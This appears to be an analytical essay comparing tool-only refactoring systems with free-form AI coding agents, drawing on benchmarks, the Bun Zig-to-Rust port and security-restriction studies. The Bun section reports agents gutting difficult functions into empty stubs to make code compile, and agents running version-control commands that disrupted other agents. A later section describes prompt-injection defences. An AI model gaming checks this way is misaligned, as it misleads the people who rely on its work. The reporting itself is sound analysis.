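1. If the right answer depends on something outside the code, ask a person who knows. Leave the call marked until the answer arrives.
2. If a mistake would be hard to undo, test the change on a copy and have a person approve it, whoever or whatever makes it.
3. If many of the other calls follow one pattern, compare their number with the break-even threshold. Write a new operation if it is high enough.
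4. If a call fits no large group but has tests that would fail after a wrong edit, give it to a sandboxed agent and review the result.
5. If the tests are too weak for that, write a better test first, give the call to a person, or leave it marked.

The first question is whether a call needs judgement, because a wrong guess about the time zone can pass every later check. Suppose 60 of the 300 calls need a decision from the delivery team but appear on only five kinds of page. The team can settle all 60 by making one decision for each kind of page, and the codemod can then convert those calls from a list. Another ten calls print dates on customs forms, which the shop cannot take back after sending them, so a person edits and checks each one.

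Of the remaining 230 calls, 180 follow one pattern. With AI help, a new operation for them would take 7.6 hours in all, compared with 18 hours to review an agent's edits. If the operation took 40 hours to write, the agent would be the better choice for so few calls, even after counting undetected errors at the rates above.

The last 50 calls have little in common. Good tests cover 35 of them, so an agent can make those edits and a person can review them in about three and a half hours. The other 15 have no useful tests and would take a person seven and a half hours to edit. If they are on pages that the shop is about to retire, it can leave them marked instead.

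## Whether tool-only systems can compete

A team making its own changes can choose whichever fallback suits it, but a company that sells an AI system for refactoring or migration also has to compete with rivals. If it limits the AI to fixed operations and a rival does not, customers may buy the rival's system because it finishes more of the job.

Three kinds of system could compete to make the online shop's time-zone change. A tool-only system would run the codemod on the 2,000 clear calls and leave the other 300 to the shop's staff. A hybrid would run the same codemod and then let an agent edit the remaining 300 calls freely. An unrestricted agent could edit all 2,300 calls in any way, with or without the codemod.

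The argument that tool-only systems will lose has four premises:

- Fixed tools leave enough work undone to matter to customers.
- Agents that edit freely finish that work acceptably.
- Customers value finished work more than assurance, meaning good grounds to trust a change without checking every line.
- No cheap hybrid keeps the assurance.

If the premises about unfinished work, agents and customers are all true, tool-only systems lose to any system that allows free-form edits. The premise about hybrids affects only whether the winner is a hybrid or an unrestricted agent.

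### Branwen's and Drexler's predictions

Gwern Branwen makes a more general version of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen's "Tool AI" only gives information, such as a suggested route on a map, and a person decides what to do with it. Branwen expects such systems to lose to agents for two reasons. First, waiting for a person slows them down. If a human supervisor takes half the time of each trading decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the overall speed. Second, agents can be more capable because they can choose what to look up, run experiments and learn from the results. An agent can also decline to act, so in principle it can always do at least as well as a Tool AI.

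A tool-only refactoring system makes some changes itself, so the point about speed applies only to the changes it leaves to staff. The shop's staff would still need 150 hours to change the 300 remaining calls, however fast the codemod runs.

An unrestricted agent can use a rename tool whenever that is the best option, so if it chooses well, it should never do worse than a system that has only the tool. Visual Studio Code's agents, however, preferred text search to a better rename tool. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent with both a command line and a web browser on 330 office tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it completed 72.1%, no better than agents that had only the command line (73.6%) or only the browser (72.4%). With the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, having both did help: the agent completed 83.0%, against 79.1%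 with only the command line and 77.6% with only the browser. Branwen's claim may therefore become more accurate as models improve.

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI does not need to be built as general agents with broad goals. Customers want particular services, such as a translated text or a designed spacecraft, and systems built for bounded tasks can provide them. If no service exists for a task, other AI services can develop one. Drexler thinks this arrangement sacrifices neither efficiency nor generality. A later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, compares it to a large organisation. Some AI systems propose competing plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and specialised systems carry it out with limited authority and resources.

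For a migration, Drexler's approach would separate planning, writing operations, applying them and checking the results. If the tool could not make some of the changes, developers would extend it. But Drexler also counts agents with stable, bounded abilities as services. A coding agent that is limited to one repository and a budget, and cannot merge its own edits, would seem to qualify. The approach therefore supports a hybrid at least as well as a tool-only system, and it gives no reason to expect a tool with a fixed list of operations to succeed.

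### How much work a fixed menu leaves

The remainder was large in the Java upgrades, where OpenRewrite completed 7% of May and colleagues' hard sample of projects and the best agent about half. Bechard and colleagues found a similar gap outside programming. They gave agents 729 tasks on three business platforms, such as creating a record or ordering equipment. Some agents could only call preset operations, while others wrote code that sent requests directly to the platform. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro:

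| Platform | Preset operations available | Success with preset operations | Success when writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | 83 | 14.2% | 78.5% |
| GitLab | 81 | 48.9% | 79.8% |
| ERPNext | 7 | 62.8% | 73.9% |

Across all the tasks, writing code raised the success rate by 35 to 40 percentage points with each of four models, mainly because the fixed tools lacked necessary operations. In one task, an agent found the iPad it was supposed to order but had no operation for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead.

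The platform with the fewest operations had the smallest gap. ERPNext's seven operations can create, read, change or delete any kind of record, while many of ServiceNow's 83 each do one narrow job. When Bechard and colleagues replaced the set of operations with a single one that could send the platform any request, the gap nearly disappeared. That operation, like IntelliJ IDEA's patch command, is effectively free-form editing.

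*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) reports a matching result for programming. Coding agents had the same success rates when limited to a single tool that ran any code they wrote. Costs tended to fall or hold steady on tasks that needed little editing, but one agent's costs rose on tasks that needed more. Having few tools is therefore no handicap if one of them can do anything, but such a limit also provides no assurance about what changes the agent will make.

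A maker of tool-only systems could object that Bechard and colleagues used only existing menus of operations. Refactoring tools have had decades of development and can analyse a whole program, so the gap of 35 to 40 points probably does not carry over to them, though its cause probably does. The number of operations matters less than whether they fit the work, as kernel developers found when they wrote their own.

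Combining operations can recover some of the lost flexibility. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models using the same functions in two ways, either requesting each call separately or writing a short script that made all the calls. Scripts did at least as well as separate requests for 11 of the models, and up to 10.6 percentage points better. The other three were older models that often wrote line breaks incorrectly, so their scripts crashed. Scripts helped most with long jobs. Claude Sonnet 5 began to leave out calls when it had to request about 70 at once, but its scripts still made all 100 in the largest test.

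A tool-only refactoring system could use scripts too. Its AI might write a loop that renames every method on a list, and a reviewer could read the loop instead of 100 separate requests. Patel and colleagues ran their scripts in an ordinary command shell, which can also edit files, so a tool-only system would have to block everything in the script except the approved operations.

### The Bun port

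The best-documented large job done by free-form editing is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner, who created Bun, was the only engineer supervising them. Up to about 64 agents worked at once, and the model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the account is not independent.

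Sumner wanted Rust code that looked as if a program had translated it line by line, but does not mention trying a fixed translator. A fixed translator would have lacked some necessary information. A Zig programmer decides when to release each piece of memory, and the code often does not state which part of the program is responsible for releasing it. Rust's compiler requires that responsibility to be clear. Before the translation began, agents traced how the program used each field of its data structures and recorded their conclusions in a table for the other agents to follow.

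The agents could edit freely, but Sumner surrounded them with checks:

1. Sumner and Claude spent about three hours writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files.
2. One agent translated each file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth made the corrections.
3. The Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.
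4. The agents repaired the program until it passed Bun's existing tests on every platform. The tests are in TypeScript, so they did not need translating, and they make over a million checks.
5. Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running, and reports that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

The reviewing agents saw only the proposed change, not the author's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled but would have freed the same memory twice.

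Some agents ran version-control commands that interfered with other agents' work, so Sumner banned those commands. When told to make the code compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty ones. Sumner had the reviewers reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped doing this within hours.

By 8 July, eight weeks after the port became Bun's main version, users and developers had found 19 new faults, all since fixed. All 19 had passed the full test suite. One came from a line like this, simplified here:

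```rust
debug_assert!(graph.insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The line adds a file to a list and checks the result. Zig's version of the check always runs, but Rust leaves `debug_assert!` out of release builds, so the released program never added the file. In another case, an agent had left a temporary number in the code, which cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

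A fixed translator could have made the `debug_assert!` mistake as well, but the temporary number is more typical of free-form work.

The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, and Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public, which supports the claim that the port was in real use.

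The port is strong evidence that agents can finish a very large job acceptably when the tests are this good. Many migrations, such as those of Spotify's data pipelines, have much weaker tests. Even when a program passes every test, it may not behave as it did before.

### Whether customers prefer finished work

The value of a migration often comes at the end. Asana could not stop maintaining Enzyme until it had converted the last file, so a tool that converted 95% of the files would have delivered much less than 95% of the benefit. Gergely thinks one of the main reasons migrations are so unpopular is that the old library must be supported throughout. He expects AI to revive projects that companies had put off for years, and cites Uber, where two engineers using AI moved 600,000 tests to a new version of JUnit in four months.

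*Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for a book on AI risk, argues that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. That demand is real, but customers may still care about assurance. According to Gergely, engineers in these migrations planned the work, designed ways to verify it and stayed involved throughout.

When the tests passed, Sumner was confident enough to merge the Rust port into Bun's main version, but not to release it to all users. Eleven rounds of security review followed, along with continuous tests that feed unusual input to Bun's parsers. Sumner evidently wanted both a complete port and assurance that it was sound, and was willing to pay for both.

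None of these customers had to choose between a finished change and a well-assured one, so their decisions cannot show which they value more. A preference for the finished change is plausible for tests and internal tools, where a mistake is usually easy to fix, but much less plausible for payments or medical records.

### The price of restrictions, and of exceptions

Researchers have measured what AI assistants lose when they are restricted for security. An assistant that reads emails and web pages may find an attacker's instructions in them, such as an order to send money. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) has a model write a program for the user's request, tracks which data in the program came from untrusted sources, and uses a policy to block some actions that depend on that data.

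*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each, with and without its policy. *SPA* (2026) made a similar comparison for another system that restricts how data may be used. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested a lighter check, which compares an action's target, such as the account receiving a payment, with a fixed list.

| Restriction | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
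|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's policy, with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL's policy, with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Data restrictions in *SPA* | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Fixed list in *The Same Zero* | 86.6% | 79.7% |

The strict policies roughly halved the number of completed tasks. Many of the others could not be done under the rules, because the user had asked for something like paying a bill according to the contents of a file. Even the lighter check blocked a legitimate payment to a new landlord, whose account was not on the list. A refactoring tool with an overly strict precondition makes the same kind of mistake when it rejects a safe change.

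Exceptions can recover much of the loss. *The LLMbda Calculus* also presents an agent called Randori, whose model can make exceptions by marking certain untrusted data as acceptable for a particular action. It must do this before the agent has read anything from outside, so an attacker's text cannot influence the decision. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks with its restrictions on. With the two other models, removing the exceptions reduced its score from 75% to 62.5% and from 64.6% to 54.2%. These differences are uncertain because there were only 16 distinct tasks. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its advantage.

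The figures do not transfer to refactoring, because CaMeL restricts where data can go, whereas a refactoring tool restricts the kinds of edit. A blocked payment also makes the whole banking task fail, while a person or agent can take over an unfinished migration. The use of exceptions transfers better. A hybrid treats each free-form edit as an exception to the rule that only the tool may change code, and a reviewer can replay the tool's operations to see exactly where the exceptions are.

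This kind of hybrid seems to add little overhead. In the upgrade experiments, agents did as well starting from a fixed program's edits as they did without them, and nearly as well when they could not edit tests. *ClawGuard* (2026) checked agents' actions against rules during tasks that included software engineering. The agents kept most of their success and used about 5% more tokens.

The claim that no cheap hybrid keeps the tool's assurance is therefore the weakest part of the argument. But a hybrid keeps that assurance only for the edits the tool made. If a codemod converts 2,000 of the shop's 2,300 calls, that assurance covers most of the change. In the Bun port, it would have covered none of the translation, because agents wrote all of it.

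### Where assurance is worth the loss

A tool-only system can still be the better purchase if mistakes cost enough. Suppose a person needs *h* hours to finish a project that the tool cannot, and the probability of an undetected fault is higher by *e* if an agent finishes it instead. Ignoring the cost of the agent itself, the person is cheaper when a fault costs more than *h*/*e* hours of the person's wages. If *h* is 20 hours and *e* is 5%, the threshold is 400 hours of wages. A wrong date on an internal report would rarely cost that much, but sending thousands of payments to the wrong accounts easily could.

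Irreversible changes, such as those to stored data, are the clearest case, although a tool-only system needs backups and approval for them too.

Regulation could also change which system is faster. Branwen accepts that legal rules and fears of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the commercial pressure to remain. Suppose a regulator makes a hospital supplier retest its dose calculator for six weeks after any change, except for a few approved operations such as renaming. An agent might restructure the code in an hour, but the supplier would have to wait six weeks to use it. A tool-only system limited to the approved operations might improve the code less, but the supplier could use the new version the same day.

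### Operations written by AI

A tool-only system becomes more competitive if AI can quickly add to the transformations it offers. Language models already write rules that a fixed engine applies, as the tests on Linux drivers showed. A person can review each rule before the system may use it.

Bechard and colleagues offer some evidence that a menu of tools might not have to grow forever. They let agents save notes on how to do each kind of task and reuse them later. On ServiceNow, the notes cut the average cost of a task by 43.7%, from $0.78 to $0.44, and raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. The collection grew quickly during the first third of the tasks and then levelled off, because most later tasks resembled earlier ones. On GitLab, which was already familiar to the model, the agent wrote only two note files and costs rose slightly. However, the notes were advice that the agent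 could ignore rather than fixed operations, and a real codebase may have more unusual cases than a set of test tasks.

AI-written rules can narrow the gap in completed work between a tool-only system and an unrestricted agent, but they cannot put the tool-only system ahead, because the agent can use the same rules. The tool-only system's advantage has to come from assurance, or from a supplier writing a rule once and using it for many customers. Drexler describes a similar saving for self-driving cars, which can pool their experience and share the cost of learning from it. For code, the saving depends on how much customers' programs have in common, as it did when Reyes and colleagues reused AI-written repairs.
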